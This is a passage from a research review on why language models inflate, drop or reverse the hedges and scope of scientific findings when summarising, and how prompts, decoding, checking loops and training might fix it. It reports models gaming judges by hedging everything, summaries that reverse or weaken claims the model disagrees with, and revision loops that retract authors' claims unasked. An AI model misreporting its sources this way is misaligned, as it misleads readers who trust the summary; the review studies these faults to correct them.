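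Fein and colleagues then averaged each reward model's internal activations for hedged answers and for direct ones, took the difference between the averages as a direction, and removed that component before the model computed its score. This reduced the bias against hedged answers in all five reward models. They still scored the direct version higher when they could already identify the right answer, but now scored the hedged version higher when they couldn't. Much of the original penalty therefore seems to have come from the hedged wording itself, rather than from the models' assessment of which answer was correct.

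These results come from question answering and may not apply to summaries. "I'm not entirely sure" expresses the answerer's own doubt, whereas the "may" in "naps may reduce fatigue" is part of the researchers' claim. A reward model that gives lower scores to the first kind of hedge might also do so for the second, since the two kinds share some words. The missing test would score pairs of summaries that differ only in whether they keep the source's hedge.

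There is less evidence on model judges, which increasingly replace human raters. Belem and colleagues cite work showing that expressions of certainty can influence a model's judgment of whether a statement is accurate. Some developers also penalise hedges on purpose. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training image-captioning models with a judge that compares the claims in different captions. A model could exploit such a judge by hedging everything, so the method multiplies the reward by exp(−0.1*n*), where *n* is the number of hedges above an allowed number. One extra "possibly" or "may be" reduces the reward by about 10%, and five reduce it by about 39%.

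The hedge penalty is a reasonable safeguard for captions, but it would be a bad rule for a summariser because it counts hedges without checking whether the source contained them. The number of hedges allowed also grows with the length of the text, so a short summary of a cautious paper, which has to fit several hedges into a few sentences, would be penalised most.

However, preference training does not have to make models sound more confident. In the revision test by Liao and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra weakened or withdrew far more claims than the much older GPT-4o. Both models presumably went through some form of preference training, so whether it makes a model sound more or less confident probably depends on what the developer's raters and scoring rules reward.

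### Compression

A writer who has to shorten a sentence can delete "the evidence suggests that" and still have a grammatical claim. If compression were the main cause of distortion, it should grow as outputs get shorter and mostly disappear when outputs are as long as the source.

Belem and colleagues tested both predictions on their single sentences. In a regression that controlled for the model and for similarity in meaning, shorter outputs were more likely to have gained certainty. News rewriting still increased certainty after adjusting for length, so brevity did not account for the effect of genre. When the researchers looked only at outputs within one word of the source's length, about 45% to 55% of news rewrites from each of several models still sounded more certain than the original, roughly as high as the worst rates for news rewrites of any length.

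The matched comparison has a small gap, because changing "may reduce" to "reduces" shortens a sentence by one word, so some plain deletions would have passed the filter. Still, a model that saves only one word is under little pressure to compress. A more serious limit is that the comparison used single sentences, whereas a summary of a full paper has to leave out most of the text.

Evidence from longer texts also suggests that compression is only part of the problem. In the study by Du and colleagues, models kept the doctor's level of certainty more often in short handoff summaries than in patient versions, which were supposed to preserve the whole meaning. Compression also can't explain one of the most common changes of scope that Peters and Chin-Yee recorded, the move from past to present tense, since changing "was" to "is" saves no words. Compression better explains the loss of doses,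 comparison groups and time limits, because omitting them shortens the text.

Training may create some of the pressure to be brief. Older reward models often favoured long answers, and developers have tried to correct this. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models favour short answers too much. When the researchers lengthened correct solutions to school mathematics problems from about 170 words to about 480, these models more often scored a shorter wrong solution above the correct one. Training a summariser on such scores could teach it to cut words, and qualifiers are easy to cut. This is a conjecture, but a developer can easily test it by comparing a reward model's scores for the same summary with and without the study's dose and duration.

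### The model's own beliefs

A model might also state a claim firmly because it believes the claim, meaning only that it endorses the claim when asked. If so, claims that the model believes should become firmer in its summaries, and claims that it rejects should become weaker.

Belem and colleagues found no sign of this. They asked the models whether they supported or opposed each scientific finding, and how strongly, and combined the answers into one score. They then compared the score with the direction and size of the change in certainty. The correlation was about −0.1, close to zero and opposite in sign to what the theory predicts. But a model would probably firmly reject few published findings, and a narrow range of beliefs makes a correlation hard to detect.

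In an October 2026 experiment, reported in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues wrote 940 pairs of documents. The documents averaged 264 words, and each presented a claim as the conclusion of a large multi-institution study. Both documents in a pair used the same template, but one contained a claim that models accept and the other a conflicting claim. The subjects included health misinformation, social stereotypes, false facts, mathematics and open questions.

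The researchers had 22 *checkpoints* (saved versions of a model, some from partway through training) summarise every document, and a model judge labelled the summaries. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, with or without a separate disclaimer. The *faithfulness gap* is the percentage of faithful summaries for the accepted claims minus the percentage for the conflicting ones.

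Every checkpoint had a gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest, summarising 99% of the accepted claims faithfully but only 67% of the conflicting ones. The table gives the gap in percentage points at each training stage for the four models with public checkpoints from successive stages.

| Model | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
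| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The developers of these models used *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The gap at least doubled at this stage in all four models. The last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, changed it much less. In a separate measurement on OLMo-3 7B, the pretrained model favoured faithful summaries over unfaithful ones on safety-related subjects more strongly than the final model did, and this tendency dipped most after preference training.

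Comparing checkpoints shows when the gap grew but not which training data caused it, so Zahraei and colleagues ran the training themselves, starting from the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. With the full data, the gap was 9.7 points after fine-tuning and 21.8 after preference training, so fine-tuning produced nearly half of it. They then repeated both stages without the examples that teach safe behaviour. The final gap fell from 40.4 to 32.9 points on safety-related subjects but rose from 20.8 to 25.0 on facts and mathematics. The safety examples therefore caused some of the unfaithfulness on safety-related subjects, but about four-fifths of the gap there remained without them.

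A second intervention had a larger effect, reducing the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points. The researchers built new preference pairs in which the preferred answer was a faithful summary of a disputed source, and reran only the preference stage of Tulu-3 8B. What the pairs reward clearly affects the gap, but this does not prove the mechanism Zahraei and colleagues propose, that the original pairs penalised faithful summaries.

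Their own test of the Tulu 3 reward model only partly supports that mechanism. The reward model scored the faithful response higher in 97% of pairs on open questions and 79% on safety-related ones, but in only 23% of pairs where the source stated a false fact. The researchers had written these responses from templates. When they used model-written summaries instead, the difference on safety-related subjects was no longer statistically significant.

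These results do not directly measure lost hedges. The documents presented their claims as well established, so there was little doubt to remove, and the judge could label a claim as weakened by a summary but not as strengthened. Much of the gap came from summaries that reversed the source's claim. On safety-related subjects, Tulu-3 70B did this in 6% of summaries after fine-tuning and 47% after preference training. Zahraei and colleagues write that preference training "trains away the hedges and disclaimers" that would have made the override visible. Their figures do not support that for hedges, because the share of summaries that weakened the claim rose from 2.3% to 4.9%.

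Disbelief seems to lower the certainty of a summary when it has any effect. The researchers also had seven models summarise 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation. Reversals almost disappeared, and the most common fault was weakening the claim, which happened in 23% to 34% of summaries after a plain request. This is certainty deflation, and it misreports the post even if a reader might welcome the extra doubt.

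The two belief studies conflict less than they first appear to. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* found an average gap of about zero on open political, historical and scientific questions, where models have no confident view. Models probably have no confident view on many new research findings either, which would explain why Belem and colleagues found no link between belief and certainty. Belief matters more when a paper contradicts what the model has learned. Developers should test models on such papers separately, because a good average score may hide summaries that reverse a surprising result.

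### Recognising a hedge and keeping it

The snippet test by Du and colleagues suggests that a model can drop hedges even when it can tell "possible" from "probable". Gemini 2.5 Flash saw 500 diagnoses, 100 from each level of uncertainty, and named the right level for 78.4% of them. Yet in its own summaries and patient versions, it kept the right level for less than half of the diagnoses it mentioned.

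The mix of cases doesn't explain the difference. The full benchmark has more firm negatives such as "no pneumonia", which are the easiest to recognise, and fewer indeterminate cases. Weighting the model's score on each level by how common that level is gives about 80%. The model's understanding may be better than its score, because the rule-generated answer key contains errors.

Du and colleagues conclude that the model can recognise uncertainty but gives too little weight to preserving it when a summary must also be brief and fluent. Their comparison between labelling and summarising is not quite fair, because the labelling task pointed to one diagnosis in a short snippet, while a summariser has to find several in a long document. The model labelled snippets no less accurately when it saw several at once, but ranking the diagnoses from most to least certain was harder. It ranked two correctly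 in 86% of cases, but all five in only 48%.

The effect of a simple instruction also supports the priority account. Telling Gemini to keep hedged statements hedged helped in both clinician summaries and patient versions. The effect was smaller in patient versions, where the share of diagnoses that kept their level of certainty rose from 39% to 46%. The instruction did not explain what "possible" means, so the model must already have been capable of those gains. The remaining losses are harder to explain. Some may come from real confusion between neighbouring levels, and some may appear only because the scoring method misses hedges in everyday phrasing.

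GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model, showed a similar gap in Zyskind's tests. It nearly always identified open research questions as open when asked directly, but seldom made this clear in its ordinary answers.

This evidence counts somewhat against another suggestion by Peters and Chin-Yee, that newer models suffer from *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new material destroys an earlier skill. A model that had lost the ability to distinguish hedged claims from firm ones should fail when asked to do so directly, and Gemini mostly succeeded. Peters and Chin-Yee did not test Gemini, though, and recognising the scope of a claim may be a different skill from recognising its certainty.

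Given the recognition results, models seem to have most of the ability they need, so the later stages of training are a better place for a developer to start than pretraining. To choose between fine-tuning and preference training, the developer can run the same test of hedges and scope on the checkpoints saved before and after each stage. If the model already drops hedges or widens claims after fine-tuning, that suggests a problem with the example summaries. If it only starts doing so after preference training, the problem is more likely to be in the raters, the preference pairs or the reward model. Anyone can run this comparison on Tulu-3 and OLMo-3, whose intermediate checkpoints are public.

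## What prompts, sampling settings and checking can fix without training

Without retraining a model, a user can still change the prompt and often the temperature, and can check the draft afterwards. Instructions that name hedges or certainty help, but in published tests, models given them still changed well over a third of claims. The evidence on temperature conflicts. Automatic checking is promising, but no test published by early December 2026 seems to have measured whether it preserves hedges and scope in science summaries.

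### Asking for accuracy

Peters and Chin-Yee compared a plain request for a summary with two longer requests. One added "take a deep breath and work on this problem step by step", which had improved accuracy in earlier research on other tasks. The other told the model "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing". The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion; 20 of the abstracts already had one.

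| Model | Plain request | Step by step | No inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Asking models to avoid inaccuracies multiplied the odds of a broad conclusion by 1.90 (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The step-by-step prompt made no significant difference overall, though LLaMA did better with it and DeepSeek did worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model in the table that did better when asked to avoid inaccuracies.

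Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant tends to make them think of one. They did not test this idea, and it fits poorly with other studies in which prohibitions helped. A simpler explanation is that the word "inaccuracies" doesn't specify the fault, since a model can broaden a claim without adding a false fact, for example by changing "was" to "is". That explains why the instruction might not help, but not why it made the problem worse. Length could have contributed, because a summary counted as broad if it contained even one broad result. A model that responds to a request for accuracy by reporting more results has more chances to broaden one.

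Asking newer models for accuracy can cause the opposite fault, unsupported qualifications. Liao and colleagues asked three models to revise paragraphs for scientific accuracy, without mentioning peer review. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 added as many unsupported qualifications as when they were told the paragraph had to hold up under review. GPT-6 Astra added about 80% as many and retracted the authors' claims just as often. Astra added fewer qualifications when asked to make each claim "as strong as the evidence warrants", but still far more than when asked to polish the text. Such a request invites the model to judge the evidence itself instead of reporting the authors' judgement, as a summariser has to.

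### Naming what the model should keep

Du and colleagues added a paragraph of instructions to their prompts for clinical documents. It included "Do not convert uncertain or hedged statements into definite statements" and told the model to use only the source and preserve its level of detail. The next table shows the share of diagnoses that kept the doctor's level of certainty, without and with these instructions. The first rate covers only the diagnoses the model still mentioned, and the second covers all the marked ones.

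| Task | Model | Level kept, of diagnoses mentioned | Level kept, of all diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician summary | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43% → 63% | 24% → 42% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% → 63% | 23% → 39% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 44% → 56% | 24% → 33% |
| Patient rewrite | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34% → 43% | 11% → 16% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39% → 46% | 18% → 22% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 38% → 48% | 18% → 24% |

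The first rate rose by 7 to 19 percentage points. The share of diagnoses that became more hedged stayed at about 1% to 2%, so the models did not achieve this by hedging everything. They also mentioned more of the diagnoses, so the gain did not come from leaving out the difficult ones.

Because Du and colleagues added all the instructions at once, the sentence about hedges may not account for all of the improvement. The instruction to preserve detail could explain why the models mentioned more diagnoses. The added paragraph also specified a professional, neutral tone, while the patient prompt already specified a supportive tone and plain language. These competing demands may be one reason the patient versions improved less.

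Belem and colleagues added three short instructions one at a time, so their test shows more clearly what each contributes. They told five models to preserve the meaning of a scientific finding, then also not to hallucinate, and finally to "preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". With all three instructions, shifts in certainty fell from 50.6% to 40.1% of paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% of news sentences. The instructions removed most of the extra distortion from asking for news style.

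Much of the improvement came from a version of the prompt that didn't mention certainty, which reduced distortion to 42.8% for paraphrases and 47.3% for news. Adding the certainty instruction mainly changed the direction of the errors. The share of paraphrases that overstated certainty fell from 24.6% to 19.4%, but about 21% of those produced with the finished prompt were less certain than their source.

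Some of the remaining 40% are false alarms by the model judge. If the judge made errors as often here as in its test on edited findings, the true share of distorted paraphrases fell from about 46% to 33%. This correction is rough because the test used artificial edits and an earlier version of the judge's question.

### How the prompt results fit together

These studies gave different instructions and counted different faults. Du and colleagues and Belem and colleagues told the model which property to keep and then measured that property, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee asked for accuracy in general and measured scope. A model can keep a claim's certainty and still broaden its scope, so improvement on one measure is weak evidence of improvement on the other.

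The obvious missing test is of a prompt that explicitly mentions scope. Peters and Chin-Yee propose one version, in which a developer's software adds a request for the past tense to every prompt without showing the user, but they didn't test it. Always asking for the past tense would also narrow findings that were stated in the present tense in the source, so telling the model to keep the source's tense would be more faithful.

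In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, Jaaouine and King (2025) gave six models eight abstracts on yeast biotechnology and, instead of adding instructions, repeated one or two sentences from each abstract at the end of the prompt. The summaries then shared more words with the abstracts, whether the repeated sentences were key ones or random ones. Repeating the sentence that contains the main hedge might help a model keep the hedge, but word overlap can't show this, since a summary can copy twenty words and still drop "may".

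### Why balanced errors are still errors

Among the paraphrases that Belem and colleagues collected with the full prompt, 19.4% were more certain than the original finding and 20.7% were less certain, so 40.1% changed the finding's strength. A developer who tracked only the average direction of change would see the prompt as a success, because the two percentages differ by only 1.3 points.

If a tool turns "may reduce" into "reduces" for one drug and "reduced" into "may have reduced" for another, the errors cancel out in the average change in certainty. But patients usually see one summary at a time, so each error misleads a different patient. A developer could even bring the average to zero by adding hedges at random. Evaluations should therefore report the total rate of distortion first, then separate rates for inflation and deflation to show what kind of correction the system needs.

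### Temperature

Lowering the temperature takes less effort than rewriting a prompt, but the two direct tests point in opposite directions.

| | Peters and Chin-Yee | Belem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Temperatures compared | 0 and 0.7 | 0 and 1 |
| Task | Summarise an abstract | Paraphrase one finding or rewrite it as news |
| Measure | Any broad conclusion in the summary | Any shift in certainty |
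| Result at temperature 0 | Odds of a broad conclusion 76% lower | Distortion 9% to 20% higher, mostly inflation |

The 76% is a reduction in odds, so if half the summaries were broad at temperature 0.7, about 19% would be broad at temperature 0. The standard error implies a 95% interval from roughly 50% to 88%, so the direction of the effect is clear but its size is uncertain. The estimate comes from 400 summaries by models that Peters and Chin-Yee could run through a developer interface. It excludes ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and the newer Claude models, which they used through chat websites.

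In the higher temperature setting used by Belem and colleagues, the models also drew only from the most probable words, whose probabilities together reached 0.9. Switching to temperature 0, known as *greedy decoding*, increased distortion most for Llama 3.3 70B.

The same mechanism could explain both results. Greedy decoding removes a "may" that is less probable than a firm verb, but it keeps the source's "was" when that is the most probable word. Suppose a model gives "was" a probability of 0.8 and "is" 0.2 in each of a summary's five result sentences. At a temperature of 0.7, it would write "is" about 12% of the time. If the choices were independent, nearly half of its summaries would contain at least one "is" and would therefore count as broad under the coding rule used by Peters and Chin-Yee. At temperature 0, the model would always write "was", so none of the summaries would count as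 broad.

Nobody has tested this explanation, and the tasks also differ. Belem and colleagues' paraphrasing prompt told models to avoid copying phrases, which discourages them from reusing the source's cautious wording, but a plain request to summarise leaves them free to copy it. Separating the effects of task, model and measure would require scoring the same summaries for both scope and certainty at several temperatures.

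Temperature seems to matter little for faithfulness in general. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared human summaries with those of five models at temperatures of 0, 0.3 and 0.7, and with both a detailed and a minimal prompt. The human summaries won 68% to 74% of the faithfulness comparisons across all conditions. Their share was 68% with the detailed prompt and 74% with the minimal one, so detailed instructions helped the models somewhat, but the human summaries still won most comparisons.

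Temperature 0 makes outputs more repeatable and may reduce broad claims when a model summarises abstracts, but it does not stop models from dropping hedges. Du and colleagues ran all their models at 0, and without added instructions the models still turned about two in five of the diagnoses they mentioned into definite ones. A developer should compare at least two settings on the system's own texts, because the setting that better preserves scope may be worse at preserving the original level of certainty.

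### Drafting, checking and revising

A prompt is meant to prevent errors, while a checking loop looks for them after the model writes, when software can compare each sentence with the source. A loop for hedges and scope would work as follows.

1. The model drafts a summary.
2. A checker lists the summary's claims and finds the source passage behind each one, including limits stated in neighbouring sentences.
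3. It compares each pair once for certainty and once for scope, looking for changes in both directions.
4. For each mismatch, it records the fault and the source wording that would correct it.
5. An editor model changes only the faulty words, and the checker compares the result with the source again. After two or three rounds, any remaining mismatch goes to a person.

For the invented study of night-shift nurses, the draft might say "Short naps reduce nurses' errors". The checker would find "was associated with fewer medication errors over four weeks" in the study and report that the draft makes a causal claim and omits the time limit and the type of error. The editor could then write "Among night-shift nurses, a 20-minute nap was associated with fewer medication errors over four weeks".

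Researchers have built similar loops for other kinds of error. In *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026), a model writes a one-sentence diagnosis and a correction for each suspect claim, then rewrites the summary with an instruction to change nothing else. This makes the revision less likely to damage sentences that were already right. But the system looks for contradictions, so it can miss a dropped hedge, since "naps reduce fatigue" does not contradict "naps may reduce fatigue". It also consults Wikipedia and web search results, which could lead it to "correct" a faithful summary of a surprising study.

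An *entailment* test comes closer to what a science summariser needs. A source entails a sentence if the sentence must be true whenever the source is. "Naps may reduce fatigue" doesn't entail "naps reduce fatigue", so a good entailment checker would flag the inflation. It would miss deflation, though, because a source that firmly reports an effect also entails the weaker claim that there may be one.

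*Attributable by Construction* (2026) tested a system that summarises several news articles together, with and without a verification step. Verification raised one faithfulness score from 0.86 to 0.91. The improvement is modest, and all the automatic scores were based on entailment, so a similar kind of model both filtered the text and graded it. *ScholarSum* (2026) repeatedly revises summaries of scientific papers, using a "teacher" module to look for unsupported content. In its case study, revision restored missing numbers and corrected terminology, which could help with scope, but the example does not track hedges.

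In the closest direct test of how a loop affects claim strength, Liao and colleagues had a model review a paragraph as a peer reviewer would, list its weaknesses and revise it, for three rounds. After one round, GPT-6 Astra had retracted 25% of the authors' claims, GPT-5.6 Sol 18%, GPT-5.5 11% and Claude Opus 5.5 1%. When the same loop asked only for polishing, none of the three models tested retracted more than 0.6% in any round.

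More rounds did not reliably reduce retractions. Astra's retraction rate fell to 17% by the third round, while Claude's rose to nearly 5%. Some added caution was to be expected, since the prompt told each model to address its own review. Some retractions may also have been justified by evidence elsewhere in the paper. But a summariser that follows this procedure would report its own doubts in place of the paper's conclusions. The checker should therefore only check whether each claim matches the source, not look for flaws in the claim itself.

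### Choosing among several drafts

In reranking, the model writes several versions, a judge compares each with the source, and the software keeps the best one without revising it. Belem and colleagues proposed this as a way to reject rewrites that change certainty, but did not test it.

Filtering rewrites with a judge might work for single sentences. Suppose 60% of a model's rewrites preserve certainty, and the judge accepts 87% of those and 10% of the rest. Of every 100 rewrites, it would accept about 52 good ones and four bad ones, so roughly 93% of the accepted rewrites would preserve certainty. The real gain would probably be smaller, because some findings are hard for the model on every attempt and the judge may miss the same errors the model makes.

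Whole summaries are harder to get right than single claims. If each of five claims independently has a 60% chance of surviving unchanged, only about 8% of drafts get all five right. With ten drafts, the chance that at least one does is still only 55%. In that case, it is more practical to correct individual claims than to search for a perfect draft. Reranking also needs a temperature above 0, since greedy decoding tends to produce the same draft each time.

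With either method, the developer should have people or a different judge evaluate the results, because a system that keeps only what one judge approves will score well with that judge even when the output contains errors the judge misses.

### A prompt to try first

The prompt below names each element to keep and asks for neither more nor less certainty than the source expresses. It does not make a general request for accuracy or invite the model to criticise the study. A checker can use the list of source sentences at the end. The prompt is untested, so a developer should compare it with a plain request on the same papers before relying on it.

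> Summarise the study below for [intended reader] in at most [number] words. Report the authors' findings without judging them. You may leave out whole findings, but for each one you include, state who or what the researchers studied, the treatment or exposure and its dose, the comparison group, the outcome and the time period, wherever the source gives them. Keep the source's tense, its level of certainty and its quantifiers, such as "some" or "most". Report an association as an association. Include any harm, null result or limitation that changes how a reader should understand a finding you include. Give advice only if the authors do, and keep it as strong or as weak as theirs. After the summary, list each finding beside the exact source sentence or sentences that support it.

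## How to train a model to keep hedges and scope

As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a training run aimed at making a model keep the hedges or scope of a scientific source. Researchers have trained models on related tasks, such as clinical notes, image captions, lay summaries and summaries of disputed claims. Those results show which methods are worth trying on science summaries, but developers would still need to test whether they work there.

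### What a model would learn from existing lay summaries

The cheapest training data are pairs that already exist, such as a paper and its press release. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer gives the model the paper and raises the probability of each token in the summary a person wrote. For a source *x* and a summary with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the loss to minimise is

L = −Σ log π(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

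where π is the probability the model gives to each token after the source and the tokens before it. Every token in the summary is a target, so if a press release says "increases" about a correlational study, the model learns that verb just as it learns the name of the disease.

In the Cardiff studies, 21% to 33% of press releases on correlational research overstated causation, and only about one in seven relevant claims had a caveat. A model that imitated these releases perfectly would reproduce both rates at temperature 1. At temperature 0, it would follow the more common pattern, so if nothing in the papers predicted which claims got a caveat, it would almost never write one. Overstated causal verbs might also become rarer, because they are in the minority. These are predictions, since nobody seems to have trained a model on press releases and measured the result.

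Plain-language summaries of medical reviews can also omit the size and certainty of an effect. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (2026) describes a text-simplification contest entry that gave GPT-4o-mini seven examples based on summaries from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews. One example deletes a risk ratio of 0.20 with a 95% confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.32, but keeps "7 studies, 105,839 participants". The reader no longer learns that the risk was about 80% lower, or that the data were compatible with a reduction anywhere from 68% to 88%. The number of participants sounds impressive but gives little indication of how precise the estimate is. Deleting the interval does no harm if the surrounding words convey the size and certainty of the effect, but a model fine-tuned on such pairs would learn to delete it whether or not they do.

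*Magical* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on lay summaries from Cochrane and the journals *eLife* and *PLOS Genetics*. It used LoRA, which leaves the model's original weights *W*₀ unchanged and trains two small matrices, *A* and *B*, so that a layer computes *W*₀*x* + *BAx* instead of *W*₀*x*. The lay versions were shorter than the expert texts in the Cochrane and *PLOS Genetics* collections but longer in *eLife*. Training a separate small LoRA on each collection mostly worked better than training one large LoRA on all three, so pooling every available lay summary may not help.

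The researchers also found that the fine-tuned model's internal activations differed between the expert texts and its own lay texts, which they interpret as a loss of meaning. Some of the difference may reflect only the change in style. Their main scores measure word overlap, which can't detect a missing "may". Their remedy trains the model to represent each expert text and its lay version alike, which assumes the two mean the same thing. If the lay version says "reduces" where the source says "may reduce", the training teaches the model to treat the inflated claim as equivalent to the original.

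### Filtering and repairing the examples

A developer can remove overstated summaries from the training data. *RIGOURATE* fine-tuned models to score a claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (overstated) against the evidence for it. A similar model could score a summary's claims against those in its source, though this use is only a proposal.

Suppose 30 of every 100 lay summaries overstate their source, and a filter on the training data catches 80% of those and wrongly rejects 10% of the rest. It would keep six overstated summaries and 63 sound ones, reducing the overstated share from 30% to about 9%. But the filter would reject more summaries of cautious papers, because hedged claims are easier to overstate. The remaining examples would mostly concern firm results, and the model would see few cases in which a writer kept a hedge. The developer should therefore compare the share of hedged source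 claims before and after filtering.

Repairing a faulty example avoids this loss. *Sci2Pol* (Wu, Furnas and colleagues, 2025) combined filtering and repair for another purpose, training models to turn papers into policy briefs. The researchers paired policy documents with the papers those documents cited, which gave 140,000 candidate pairs. OpenAI's o3 model then selected 639 pairs in which the document centred on the paper, and rewrote those documents in the style of three expert-written briefs. After fine-tuning on these pairs, Google's Gemma-27B outscored the much larger GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on the researchers' benchmark.

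The benchmark has no separate score for hedges, and a rewriting model can drop them while improving the style. Policy briefs have a section on what governments should do, so a science summariser trained on them could learn to give advice where the paper only described a result. For this task, the repair step should restore lost hedges and limits and change nothing else.

### Expert edits

Expert corrections would be better training data than unedited lay summaries, provided the experts restore lost hedges and scope. *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026) comes close to providing such data. Its experts edited model-written simplifications to preserve their scientific meaning, but its evaluation relies on automatic metrics, which may not detect a restored hedge.

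A much larger set of edits comes from hospitals. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, studied 62,811 sections of clinical notes that AI systems had drafted from conversations between doctors and patients. Clinicians' rewording introduced hedging in 4,803 sections and removed it altogether in 3,135. The most common substitution was "possibly" for "likely".

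The clinicians' edits raised the number of hedging terms in the reworded passages from 6,990 to 10,381, mostly by making the passages longer. Given the average lengths, the rate rose only from about 2.9 to 3.0 terms per 100 words. The list of hedging terms also included "if" and "or", which often express no doubt. The increase is therefore weak evidence that experts put back the doubt that models leave out.

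The edits have another limitation as training data. A clinician who changes "likely" to "possibly" may be correcting how the draft reports the conversation, or may be adding a judgement from an examination that wasn't in the model's input. Training on the second kind of edit would teach a summariser to change its source's certainty. Editors who produce training data should therefore work only from the source, and label each change as a correction to certainty, scope or something else.

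### Pairs that differ in one hedge or limit

Preference training needs pairs of summaries in which one is better than the other. If people choose between two ordinary drafts, their choice may depend on style or length, and Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that raters favour confident, broad answers. The summaries in a matched pair differ in only one way, which removes these other influences. The pairs below use the invented study of night-shift nurses, in which a 20-minute nap "was associated with fewer medication errors over four weeks" and "may also reduce fatigue".

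| Preferred | Rejected | Fault in the rejected version |
|---|---|---|
| The nap may reduce fatigue | The nap reduces fatigue | Certainty inflation |
| The nap was associated with fewer medication errors | The nap may have been associated with fewer medication errors | Certainty deflation |
| Night-shift nurses who napped made fewer medication errors | Nurses who napped made fewer medication errors | Broader population |
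| Nurses made fewer medication errors over four weeks | Nurses made fewer medication errors | Missing time limit |

Such pairs are easy to make because a model can write them. Belem and colleagues, for example, tested their judge on findings that models had edited. No one seems to have trained a science summariser on such pairs. However, *Edit Policy-Aligned Text Simplification* (2025) trained a model for general text simplification on preference pairs that other models had built, so human-written pairs may not be necessary.

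The main risk is that the model learns to add hedges without looking at the source, which can happen if the preferred version usually contains "may". The remedy is to use each pair of hedged and firm sentences twice, with two sources that differ only in the hedge. The hedged sentence is preferred when the source contains "may reduce", and the firm one when it contains "reduced". The model can then tell which version is better only by reading the source.

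Pairs with a single difference also score well on one proposed measure of quality. *DCRM* (2025) scores a pair higher when it contains many of the differences a developer wants to teach and few differences overall. A pair that differs only in "may" has almost no irrelevant differences. But if a reward model measures the wanted difference, its scores have to reflect the hedge, and a reward model that gives hedged text lower scores could favour the wrong version.

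### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, can use these pairs as they are. For a source *x*, a faithful summary *f* and an inflated one *i*, the loss is

L = −log σ(β[log(π(*f*|*x*)/π₀(*f*|*x*)) − log(π(*i*|*x*)/π₀(*i*|*x*))])

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to a whole summary, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy saved before this stage. The first logarithm is the change in the faithful summary's log-probability since this stage began, and the second is the same change for the inflated summary. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the first change increases relative to the second, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the frozen copy.

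The formula also shows why each pair should appear with two sources, one hedged and one firm. If a model favours the hedged sentence by the same amount whatever the source, the number in square brackets is *m* when the source is hedged and −*m* when it is firm. With β*m* = 1, the losses are 0.31 and 1.31, an average of 0.81. A model with no preference has an average loss of 0.69, so always favouring the hedged sentence is worse than having no preference. The average can fall below 0.69 only if the model's preference depends on the source.

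In the closest test, described earlier, Zahraei and colleagues halved the faithfulness gap of Tulu-3 8B by rerunning its preference stage with new pairs. Prompting for faithfulness was less dependable. It helped most of the 15 models they tested but made five less faithful, including the released Tulu-3 8B, which lost 5.2 percentage points. The new pairs targeted summaries that override the source, a cruder fault than dropping a "may", so training a model to keep hedges and scope may not produce a gain of the same size.

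One-word differences could also cause a problem called *likelihood displacement*. The loss depends only on the gap between the two summaries' log-probabilities. That gap grows by 2 if training raises the faithful summary's log-probability by 2 and leaves the inflated one's unchanged. It also grows by 2 if the faithful summary's falls by 1 and the inflated one's falls by 3, even though the model is now less likely to write either. According to *DPO-Shift* (2025), the model then favours answers outside the pair. For a summariser, that could be a third wording whose certainty nobody has checked.

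Researchers disagree about which pairs are most at risk. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) reviews several studies that attribute the problem to similar pairs but measure similarity in different ways. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) found that the number of edited words predicted the problem poorly outside controlled settings, and that similarity in the model's internal representations predicted it better. Pairs that differ in one hedge will therefore not necessarily fail, but they should be monitored.

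The developer should record the probability of the faithful summaries during training as well as the gap. If that probability falls, the developer can add the supervised fine-tuning loss on those summaries, or scale down the rejected summary's term by a factor between 0 and 1, as *DPO-Shift* proposes. With a factor of 0.5, the case in which both summaries become less likely would raise the number in brackets by only 0.5, while raising the faithful summary's log-probability by 2 would still raise it by 2.

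### Reinforcement learning on individual claims

Reinforcement learning scores summaries that the model writes during training, so it can penalize errors the model may make that no one thought to include in DPO's fixed pairs. In the closest tested system, Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations (*Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*).

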